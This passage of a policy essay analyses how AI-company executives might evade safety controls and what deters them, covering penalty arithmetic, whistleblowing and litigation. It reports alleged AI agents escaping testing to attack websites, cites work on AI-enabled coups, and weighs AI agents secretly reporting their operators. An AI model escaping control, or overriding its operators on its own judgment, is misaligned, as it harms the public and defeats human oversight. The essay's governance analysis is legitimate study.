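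Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Layers protect well against independent mistakes but less well against a chief executive who sets the deadline for every layer, because the same pressure can weaken them all at once.

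## What evasion pays and what it costs

Pressure from above makes it easier for an executive to get around a control, but the executive still needs a reason to do it. Economists model the decision as a comparison between what the evader gains and what the evader can expect to lose. On this view, evasion is unprofitable only if:

*gain < probability of detection × probability of personal punishment once detected × size of the penalty*

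The punishment has to fall on the insiders themselves because other people pay most of a fine on the company. Dyck and colleagues point out that managers who own only a small part of a company may be willing to commit a fraud that costs the company more than it brings in.

### A worked example

Suppose an executive would gain $10 million by hiding a violation. The chance of detection is 0.33, as in the Arthur Andersen study, and a detected executive has a 0.3 chance of personal punishment, a figure invented for this example. The overall chance of punishment is 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.099, or about 10 percent. The penalty must exceed $10 million ÷ 0.099, or about $101 million, to make the violation unprofitable.

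The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| None | $101 million |
| Punishment comes 7.3 years later, and the executive discounts future losses by 5 percent a year | $144 million |
| The same delay, discounted by 10 percent a year | $203 million |
| The chance of detection doubles to 0.66 | $51 million |
| The chance of personal punishment triples to 0.9 | $34 million |

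The 7.3-year delay is the OECD's average for foreign bribery cases that ended in 2013. Anything that makes detection more likely, such as rewards for whistleblowers, reduces the penalty needed to deter evasion.

Few executives could pay $101 million. If this one has $30 million, including the $10 million gain, a fine can't take more than that, and the expected loss is only about $3 million. Even if detection were certain, a 0.3 probability of punishment would make the expected loss $9 million, still less than the gain. Detection and punishment both have to become more likely. If each had a probability of 0.6, the expected loss would be $10.8 million, slightly more than the gain. The threat of prison helps because it doesn't depend on how much money the offender has.

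The true chance of personal punishment may well be low. The alleged frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied all ended in settlements. The researchers attribute this to directors' and officers' insurance, which doesn't cover executives convicted in court and so gives executives a strong reason to settle before a verdict.

Some companies seem to weigh the odds this way. *Short-Changing Compliance* (Armour, Gordon and Min, 2018) cites research on the chemical company DuPont, whose internal documents indicated that polluting was a rational decision because enforcement was unlikely.

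Many people don't calculate like this. Executives who have persuaded themselves that a rule doesn't apply don't think they are violating it, so they don't consider the odds of punishment. Those who have bent rules for years without trouble may treat a 10 percent chance of punishment as zero, while more nervous colleagues may overestimate it. Most executives presumably wouldn't falsify a test result whatever the odds, because they think it is wrong. The formula is therefore more useful for finding ways to make evasion less attractive than for predicting who will evade.

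### Executives who sell before the penalty arrives

Armour and colleagues argue that paying executives in shares leads them to spend too little on compliance. A compliance program costs money now and mostly saves money later, when the company avoids a penalty or pays a smaller one. An executive who sells their shares before then misses much of the benefit.

In one example, a chief executive holds shares for six years, roughly the average time in the job, and then sells them. The company has a 5 percent chance each year of facing an investigation for misconduct by its employees. The chance of at least one investigation within *t* years is 1 − 0.95^*t*, which is about 26 percent after six years and 64 percent after twenty.

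If the example includes a single penalty of $100 million, and future losses are discounted by 5 percent a year, the expected cost to a shareholder who never sells is about $50 million. Only about $23 million of that falls within the chief executive's six years. A program that removed the risk entirely for $30 million would therefore be worth its price to the long-term shareholder but not to the chief executive.

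This argument depends on investors being unable to judge the compliance program. If they could, the share price would fall as soon as the company neglected compliance, and the chief executive would lose money immediately. Companies publish little about their programs. Armour and colleagues suggest this is because an executive who announced heavy spending on compliance might alarm investors, since the companies most prone to misconduct benefit most from strong compliance.

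Surveys don't fill the gap very well. A survey by the accounting firm PwC reported that 20 percent of companies had a board-level compliance committee in 2016. But Armour and colleagues checked data on public companies and found that only 3.4 percent had a separate compliance committee, and 5.1 percent had any committee with "compliance" in its name.

An executive paid only in share options has little financial reason to stop a bad outcome from becoming a disastrous one. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it is worth nothing when it expires whether the share price is slightly below that level or has collapsed. Armour and colleagues cite earlier research that links options to accounting manipulation and to underinvestment in safety precautions.

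Directors of American public companies now also receive most of their pay in shares, which may give them the same short horizon as the executives they oversee. Armour and colleagues propose that directors who fail in their oversight of compliance should give back some of this pay, in proportion to the failure and the harm to the company. No director would repay more than they had received in shares, because unlimited liability might push boards to overspend on compliance. Delaware's courts could adopt the scheme, or shareholders could demand it before approving share awards.

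Armour and colleagues acknowledge that there is little quantitative research on compliance programs, which makes the model hard to test. The model also describes executives who neglect compliance because it is expensive, whereas an executive who intends to evade the rules would prefer a weak compliance function even if a strong one were free. The proposed repayments would deter such an executive only indirectly, by making directors more watchful.

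### What refusing costs a compliance officer

The people who might stop the executive also stand to gain or lose personally. Senior managers often control the compliance chief's hiring, pay and dismissal.

A hypothetical compliance officer earns $500,000 a year and learns that the chief executive is breaking the law. If she objects, she has a 40 percent chance of losing her job and would need a year to find a similar one, so objecting costs her $200,000 on average. If she keeps quiet, she has the same 10 percent chance of punishment as the executive in the earlier example. If her penalty would be $1.5 million, the amount Binance's former compliance chief agreed to pay, silence costs her about $150,000 on average, which is less than objecting.

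If the board alone could dismiss her, and this reduced her chance of losing the job to 10 percent, objecting would have an expected cost of $50,000 and become the cheaper choice. The odds are invented, but the example shows how protection from dismissal could change the decision of someone who is neither unusually brave nor dishonest.

Pay can also weaken compliance. Morse, Wang and Wu (2015), in *Executive Gatekeepers*, studied general counsels, who are expected to prevent misconduct but also belong to the executive team. They estimate that tying these lawyers' pay one standard deviation more closely to the share price diverts them from at least two-thirds of their work on preventing securities fraud.

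A general counsel who can restrain executives' share trades may be less effective against a fraud that has raised the share price, because exposing it would reduce the value of the lawyer's own shares.

There is little good evidence on whether the reporting line itself changes outcomes. Companies whose compliance chiefs report to the board probably also have directors who take compliance more seriously, so comparing them with other companies could exaggerate the effect. The American sentencing guidelines favour a direct line to the board, but this reflects the Sentencing Commission's judgement about what should work and doesn't show that the line prevents crime.

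Personal liability can make compliance officers either more or less candid. Before a violation, the threat of a fine gives them a reason to refuse and to put their objections in writing. Once they have gone along with a violation for a year, the same threat gives them a reason to stay silent, because reporting it to the authorities would mean confessing their own involvement. They may also avoid asking questions if the answers would oblige them to act. Authorities could reduce this problem by protecting officers who report promptly and punishing only those who took part or lied.

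### Recovering pay and punishing individuals

When a public company restates (corrects) its published accounts, the SEC requires it to recover incentive pay that executives received up to three years before the restatement, according to Compliance Week's *All Compensation articles*. But an AI executive who hid a failed safety test might never cause a restatement. The rule would also probably not cover a founder's largest asset, the shares they have held since starting the company, because these were never incentive pay.

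Taking back the gain is rarely enough by itself to deter a violation. If the executive in the earlier example lost only the $10 million gain, and always lost it after detection, the expected loss would be $3.3 million. Pay recovery can deter on its own only if it takes much more than the violation brought in, such as three years of bonuses for one inflated quarter. Its deterrent effect can be calculated in theory but is harder to demonstrate.

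Fines on individuals can deter misconduct better than fines on companies. Authorities often keep company fines too low to deter misconduct because they worry about harming innocent employees and customers, according to Stanford CDDRL's page on *Incentives for Corporate Misconduct, Executive Salaries, and Voluntary Compliance Programs*. Large fines on managers avoid this problem. Shareholders who profit from misconduct might try to offset the fines by giving managers more shares, but this is very expensive in the theoretical model the page describes. That result assumes shareholders have no cheaper way to compensate managers, and a manager's wealth still limits how large a fine they can pay.

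The Justice Department's March 2026 enforcement policy still emphasises individual accountability but applies only to companies, according to A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy*. A guilty executive therefore can't use it to get leniency by confessing.

### Credit for companies that report themselves

A good compliance program can increase a company's legal costs because, while it prevents some offences, it exposes others that would have stayed hidden. Armour and colleagues note that its overall effect on the company's penalties is therefore uncertain. Governments offer lower penalties to companies with good programs partly to make the programs worth having. Credit for self-reporting gives a company a reason to disclose what its program finds.

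The DOJ's 2026 policy makes the reward for self-reporting fairly predictable. The DOJ promises not to charge companies that meet the policy's conditions, which Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* describes as a guarantee. Companies that narrowly miss the conditions now get a smaller discount than before.

The department also won't impose an outside monitor on a company that reports itself and cooperates fully, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). This makes disclosure cheaper for the company, but no monitor will watch the executives who remain.

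The guilty executive would still rather keep quiet. In the worked example, a self-report by the company raises the chance of detection from a third to certainty, which raises the expected loss for an executive with $30 million from about $3 million to $9 million. The company might avoid prosecution altogether by reporting, but the executive who could lose from a report may have a say in whether to make one.

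Nobody has shown publicly how well these incentives work. Root Martinez points out in *Do the DOJ’s Sticks and Carrots Actually Work?* that the Justice Department has not published an empirical analysis of its rewards and penalties, even though it is uniquely able to do so with the information it receives. A federal audit report had already urged the department in 2009 to evaluate its use of corporate settlements. Almost a third of the foreign bribery cases in the OECD's 2014 study began with a defendant's own report, but that figure doesn't show whether the promise of leniency persuaded those defendants to come forward.

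### What an AI executive stands to gain

Large shareholdings can make evasion at an AI company very profitable. Suppose an executive owns 1 percent of a company worth $500 billion. If releasing a model without a required test raises the company's value by 1 percent, the executive gains $50 million. With the same chances of detection and punishment as before, the penalty would have to exceed $505 million to deter the executive.

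The same shareholding would lose $2.5 billion if the untested model caused a disaster that halved the company's value. Skipping the test would lose the executive money on average if it raised the chance of that disaster by more than 2 percentage points, provided the executive still held the shares when it happened. A founder who keeps their shares for decades therefore has better incentives than the chief executive in Armour and colleagues' example, who sells after six years.

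Shareholders can't lose more than their whole investment. If a catastrophe did more damage than the company was worth, the public would bear the rest. For risks of that size, ordinary shares create the same problem as options, because an executive's loss stops growing while the harm keeps growing.

Competition makes evasion more tempting because a month's lead over a rival may be very valuable now but worthless next year, while any penalty would probably come later. AI companies could reduce this temptation by agreeing to slow down together, since a company that waited would then fall less far behind. However, such an agreement carries legal risks. AI users in two states are already suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google under antitrust law, arguing that the companies' public agreement to "pace the frontier" unlawfully limits competition, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust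 Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

An executive who expects advanced AI to transform the world may value being in charge of it more than any sum a court could take away. A fine would leave such a person with most of what they wanted, but removal from the company would not. Binance's founder kept his shares but temporarily lost the right to run the company, which could be worse than losing money for someone who mainly wants control. An executive who sincerely believes that a faster launch will save lives may accept either a fine or removal.

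Many breaches of a company's own policy carry no legal penalty. The executive then risks only discipline or dismissal, and a founder who controls the board may have little reason to fear either. The exception is breaching a published framework that California's SB 53 makes binding, but the fine is at most $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025).

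Amendments to the bill had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. If the state detected a third of violations and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be about $330,000 per violation, and the company would pay it. The amendments also exempted false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption protects people who make honest mistakes, but an executive who hid a bad result could also try to use it as a defence.

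### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The suit tests whether a state can use broad, long-standing laws to punish a company for weak internal safeguards. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which targets unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The other is public nuisance law, applied here to an alleged danger to the public.

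The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and told the state it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that OpenAI also allegedly lacked the continuous monitoring its own safety framework called for.

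No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Four advocacy groups had drawn up a broader case days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies as well as OpenAI. It seeks a court order to change their conduct, not penalties.

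If California wins on the claim that OpenAI misled the public, companies could face penalties for breaking voluntary safety promises. Executives would then take a greater risk by ignoring a published policy, although companies might respond by promising less.

California wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each of a million misled users as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. The state is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits and change its practices, which could cost more than the penalties.

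The investigation shows how hard it can be to detect violations from outside. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and of withholding details of the other incidents. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, a company can reduce its chance of punishment by withholding information even after an investigation has begun.

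The complaint names no executive. Its defendants are OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties, a common placeholder that lets plaintiffs add people or companies later. It blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. Its opening allegations don't identify a senior person who deceived the company's reviewers.

Florida's Attorney General goes further in a case filed against OpenAI in June 2026, seeking to hold Sam Altman, the chief executive, personally liable for harm from ChatGPT. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, plus damages and the return of profits, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). But the case centres on harm that a public product allegedly did to its users, so even if both states win, it may remain unclear whether a chief executive is personally liable for secretly evading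 an internal safety control.

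## Employees who know and whether they report

To hold a chief executive personally liable for evading a control, a prosecutor has to show what the executive knew and ordered. That evidence often has to come from subordinates, because few senior people can carry out a scheme alone. Siemens' managers needed colleagues to authorise payments and carry the cash. A research director who hides a bad test result needs at least the silence of the people who ran the test. Anyone asked to help can refuse, and may later be able to testify about the scheme.

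Subordinates are one of the strongest checks on a senior insider because the people carrying out a scheme already know about it, even if compliance staff may never learn that it exists.

### The arithmetic of witnesses

Suppose *n* people know about a violation, and each reports it with probability *q*, whatever the others do. The chance that one person stays silent is 1 − *q*, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − *q*)^*n*. So:

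*chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − q)^n*

If each person who knows has a 5 percent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is about 23 percent when five people know and 87 percent when 40 do. It passes 50 percent at 14 people. An executive is therefore much safer when few people know, even if those few are no more loyal than anyone else.

The report also has to reach someone willing to act. Warnings at Siemens and Binance mostly went to executives who ignored them or wanted the conduct to continue. If half of all reports end that way, each person's chance of making a useful report falls to 2.5 percent, and the chance that at least one of 40 people makes one falls from 87 to 64 percent.

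The formula's weakest assumption is that people decide independently. Colleagues share a boss, a bonus scheme and a set of rumours. Suppose that three workplaces in four are fearful, and each person there has a 1 percent chance of reporting. In the fourth, people feel safe and the chance is 17 percent. The average is still 5 percent, but the results change:

| People who know | Everyone decides independently | Fear or safety affects everyone | Everyone makes the same choice |
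|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 19% | 5% |
| 15 | 54% | 34% | 5% |
| 40 | 87% | 50% | 5% |
| 200 | More than 99.9% | 90% | 5% |

In the last column, extra witnesses don't make a report more likely, because a group that always acts together amounts to one witness. Shared loyalty has the same effect as shared fear. Staff who all believe that their company must beat a less careful rival may all decide that a skipped test is not worth reporting.

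About 13 ZTE employees took part in cleaning the company's databases. If each had independently had a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been 49 percent. But they had all signed confidentiality agreements, which gave them the same reason to keep quiet.

Shared influences can also encourage employees to come forward. The amnesty at Siemens, for example, led many to do so. Seeing a colleague report and keep their job may encourage people more than posters about the hotline do.

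### Who exposed American corporate frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines how large frauds became public. It starts with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and excludes small companies, dismissed cases and low-value settlements. This leaves 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The same economists later used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate how many frauds stay hidden.

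"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" used about 800 news articles per fraud to identify who started the chain of events that exposed it. This was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. The paper credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with exposing the Enron fraud, rather than Sherron Watkins, the Enron employee usually associated with the case.

In 64 of the 216 cases the company itself revealed the problem, mostly after a change of management or during a financial crisis. The other 152 cases break down as follows, with the analysts' share calculated from the published totals:

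| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| News media | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed more frauds than any other group apart from the companies themselves, but only about one in eight of all the frauds, counting the 64 that companies disclosed. This is far below the share of frauds that employers in ACFE's survey discovered through tips, partly because that survey includes reports that never left the company. The study may also undercount employees' role, because the researchers would have credited a journalist or short seller even if an employee had secretly tipped them off.

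Nearly every scheme in the sample must have been known to several employees, most of whom evidently said nothing that made it public. The researchers found this silence less surprising than the fact that anyone spoke.

### What money changes

Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. The government pays for much of American health care, so employees in that industry can often bring claims under the Act. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds in the study and 14 percent of those in other industries.

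Dyck and colleagues tested other explanations, including that health care is heavily regulated and that its staff might have stronger moral objections to fraud. Employees in regulated industries generally were no more likely to expose fraud. Companies with fewer layers of management had more employee whistleblowers, presumably because more people could see what executives were doing, but the health-care difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. The rewards did not seem to attract baseless claims, since a smaller share of shareholder suits was frivolous in health care than elsewhere.

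The published percentages imply only about 20 health-care cases, so two or three more or fewer whistleblowers would noticeably change the 41 percent figure. Still, the gap is large and statistically significant, and it is the study's best evidence that a policy can change whether employees speak up.

Three whistleblowers in the sample whose cases had settled received rewards of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waiting five to ten years.

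A similar share of the fines for AI safety violations would be much less attractive. Even at SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation, it would be only $150,000 to $300,000. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A reward meant to persuade people with that much at stake would need a larger source of money than these fines.

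### What reporting costs

Dyck and colleagues looked closely at 27 employee whistleblowers. Many concealed their identity (37 percent in one passage of the paper, 45 percent in another). Among those whose names were known, 82 percent (apparently 14 of 17) said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Some also had to change industry or move to another town. The lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed problems at Xerox, said Bingham would never get another job in corporate America.

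The finding that 82 percent suffered for reporting comes from a sample of people who exposed very large frauds, so it can't be applied to all employees who report something. Someone who raises a small matter with a manager faces less danger. Some people in the sample may also have spoken because they had already lost their jobs, since 29 percent of the named employees were involved in wrongful dismissal suits and the researchers couldn't always tell which came first. On the other hand, people who expected the worst retaliation probably never spoke, so the sample may leave them out.

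About a third of the named employees seem to have come forward partly to avoid being blamed for the fraud themselves. This is encouraging for investigators, because an executive's helpers have the most to fear from being blamed. Promising leniency to the first helper who reports could turn that fear into a reason to talk.

After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed companies from dismissal for reporting fraud. The share of exposed cases that employees brought to light then fell from 18 to 13 percent, and Dyck and colleagues saw no sign that the protection had encouraged reports. But auditors' share rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period, so employees' share could have fallen even if just as many of them came forward. The researchers' explanation for why the law might not encourage reports is still plausible. A law that protects someone's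 current job can't make colleagues friendly, secure the next promotion or persuade another company to hire them, and it can't save the job if the fraud bankrupts the company.

Most employees try to raise a problem inside the company before going elsewhere. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a large provider of company hotlines to show that companies whose employees used the system more went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in fines and settlements. A rise in reports may therefore be a good sign, even if a manager sees it as bad news.

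The study doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. A company whose managers listen to complaints probably has fewer serious problems to begin with and staff who are more willing to use the hotline. Most hotline reports presumably concern ordinary staff, whom managers are glad to investigate. Soltes's test messages to company hotlines usually got an answer, but none accused a top executive.

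### Legal protection for AI staff

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about advanced AI. They complained of broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

OpenAI replied that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Anthropic's safety policy also names executives to whom staff can report breaches. The companies can change these arrangements, which are of little use to an employee who distrusts the executives receiving the reports.

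California's SB 53 also gives some staff a legal right. The table compares it with two federal proposals as they stood in August 2026. The comparison is based mainly on one by Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection.

| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Amendment to the annual defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force in California | Introduced in the Senate in May 2025 | Proposed in June 2026 |
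| Who is protected | Employees responsible for managing critical safety risks | Employees working on AI | Employees and contractors |
| Which dangers count | A catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | Nearly the same |
| Does a report of lawbreaking count? | Yes, if the company broke SB 53 | Yes | Yes |
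| Where the employee can report | State or federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | Inside the company or to the government | Nearly the same |

The federal proposals would protect an employee who reasonably believes the danger is real, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. They would also stop companies from making employees agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration, where the public would never hear of them. A third proposal, a broad bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections, but Sayidali and colleagues rate them less highly.

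The difference between reporting a crime and reporting a danger matters most when an executive changes a rule instead of breaking it. If the board has dropped a test from the framework, a reviewer who objects to skipping it has no violation to report. The reviewer would have to argue under SB 53 that the release threatened a catastrophe, while a serious and specific danger would be enough under the federal bill.

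The same gap existed at OpenAI before its models attacked Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned the government, because isolating a test environment poorly might not have broken any law.

A broader test also has drawbacks. Researchers disagree about which models are dangerous, and a company may find it hard to manage someone who has reported a sincere but mistaken fear. But American law has used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in rules for government employees for decades, so courts would not have to invent its meaning.

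On 9 October 2026, three House members from both parties introduced another bill. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes it as protecting people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Those workplaces presumably include most AI companies. The bill could help an employee who knows that a company has misled the public about its safeguards, which is one of California's claims against OpenAI.

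Even under a good whistleblower law, the employee has to prove the reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she had objected to a risky product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with it. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues can't tell which account is right, but those colleagues still have to decide whether to raise the next objection.

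### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they had acted within their jobs and within the company's working norms at the time. They had also each described on social media, or in the letter, what OpenAI held against them:

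| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face attack | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies as they stood |
| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
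| Balesni | Worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Senior people supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Balesni's stated reason comes from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by campaigners critical of OpenAI.

OpenAI answered the letter the next day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several violations, but did not disclose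 the details.

More details came out later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of a September press article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and say the article damaged their own work.

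OpenAI had reason to worry about its secrets. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. Disappearing messages can also conceal misconduct. Binance's compliance chief told staff to use them when discussing American customers. But many people use them for ordinary privacy, and no one can tell from a deleted message whether its sender leaked anything.

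Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says its policies are clear, but according to the letter, "internal policies were being developed in real time" for the Hugging Face investigation. Both accounts could be partly right if the written rules were strict but managers had let people work around them for months. Suddenly enforcing such rules may be legal and still leave other employees unsure what is allowed. OpenAI could settle some of the dispute by publishing the rules that applied in September and showing how it had treated other employees who broke them.

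*OpenAI #8*, a newsletter post by thezvi, describes a similar, older case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company formally warned him for sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI later dismissed him. The main official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers six months earlier, but he says the company also told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of warning him again. The newsletter's writer had seen no denial of this account.

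OpenAI's 2026 dismissals may make the remaining staff less willing to report violations, though no one has shown that the dismissals helped an executive evade a safety rule. If people who work with outside evaluators conclude that a misjudged conversation could get them fired, they will all become more cautious. If, for example, each person's chance of reporting a violation fell from 5 to 2 percent, the chance of at least one report from 40 people would fall from 87 to 55 percent. This effect does not depend on OpenAI's intentions, because employees respond to what they believe happened.

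Existing law may not have covered what the three say they were doing. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company. Talking to METR was probably not protected under either category, because METR is a private organisation that OpenAI had invited in. OpenAI could easily meet the letter's request to set out exactly how staff may work with such groups.

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They also complained that OpenAI's August reply to an earlier inquiry had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. The lawmakers had learned of those warnings from the *New York Times*, so someone who knew about them had evidently talked to a reporter.

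### When AI does the helpers' work

All of this assumes that a senior insider needs human help. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, questions that assumption in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. People who seize power illegally have always needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom refuse. If AI systems loyal to a leader can do the same work, the leader no longer needs to persuade people to help. The paper is mainly about control of governments, but it includes the heads of AI companies among the people who could gain this kind of power.

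The same reasoning applies to a skipped safety test. If a project that once needed 40 people now needs five people and several thousand AI agents, and the agents never report anything, the chance of a report falls from 87 to 23 percent. An ordinary effort to save labour would remove most of the people who might report it, so the executive wouldn't have to intimidate anyone or choose unusually loyal staff.

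AI agents could also leave better evidence than people do. An executive can give a subordinate an improper order aloud, leaving no record, but instructions to an AI system usually exist as text, and the company's computers can store every step the system takes. A prosecutor might prefer that record to a frightened employee's memory. Its value depends on whether the executive can delete it and whether anyone has a reason to read it, because a log can't start an investigation as a human witness can.

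In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents that, like conscientious employees, obey the law even when the people they work for tell them to break it. A more ambitious version would have the agents also report violations they come across.

When serious violations are rare, even accurate AI agents can file mostly false reports. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks, and ten involve a serious violation. The agents correctly report nine of the ten, and wrongly report one innocent task in every thousand. The company then receives about 1,009 reports, and fewer than 1 percent are correct. An internal team could work through them, but sending each one to the police would be intolerable for the people accused. An AI agent also sees only part of the situation, and someone could give it false documents to get a rival investigated.

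People who worry about controlling AI have a deeper objection. An agent that secretly acts against its operators because it has judged them to be criminals is doing something that safety teams otherwise try hard to prevent. This behaviour becomes dangerous if the agent's judgement is poor or its training has gone wrong. Employees might also avoid using an assistant that could report them, or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

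Having AI agents report to a named person inside the company partly answers this objection, because a human would decide what happens next. But someone must choose that person, and a report about the chief executive is of little use if it goes to the chief executive's deputy. Whoever controls the agents' training can also remove the reporting behaviour or exempt themselves from it, so an AI company's leaders have more influence over its AI workers than they ever had over its human employees.

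Refusal has fewer of these drawbacks. An AI agent that refuses to falsify a test record does not accuse anyone or need someone to receive a report, and a person who takes responsibility for the work can overrule it. Refusal would not stop a lawful change to the safety framework, and a mistaken refusal would still waste time. But an executive who wanted the record falsified would have to find a person to do it, and that person could tell others.

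## What boards can see and do

An employee who reports a chief executive needs to reach someone with authority over the chief executive, which inside a company is normally the board of directors. The board can order an investigation, and it can dismiss the chief executive or cut their pay. But most directors have other jobs and learn about the company mainly at meetings, from papers and presentations that managers prepare. Siemens' audit committee, for example, had to ask the finance chief about gaps in the controls, and he concealed them.

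An additional problem at AI companies is that few directors could spot something odd in the results of a dangerous-capability test, though many can do so in a set of accounts. The people who could explain the test results to them usually work for the chief executive.

### What the law asks of directors

OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, so their directors have the oversight duty that Delaware judges developed in a series of shareholder lawsuits:

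| Case | What went wrong | What the court did | What the case added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caremark (1996) | A health-care company paid about $250 million after prosecutors accused it of paying doctors for referrals | Approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing | Directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system |
| Stone v. Ritter (2006) | The bank AmSouth paid $50 million for failing to report suspicious transactions | Dismissed the claim | Directors are liable only if they knew they were neglecting their duty |
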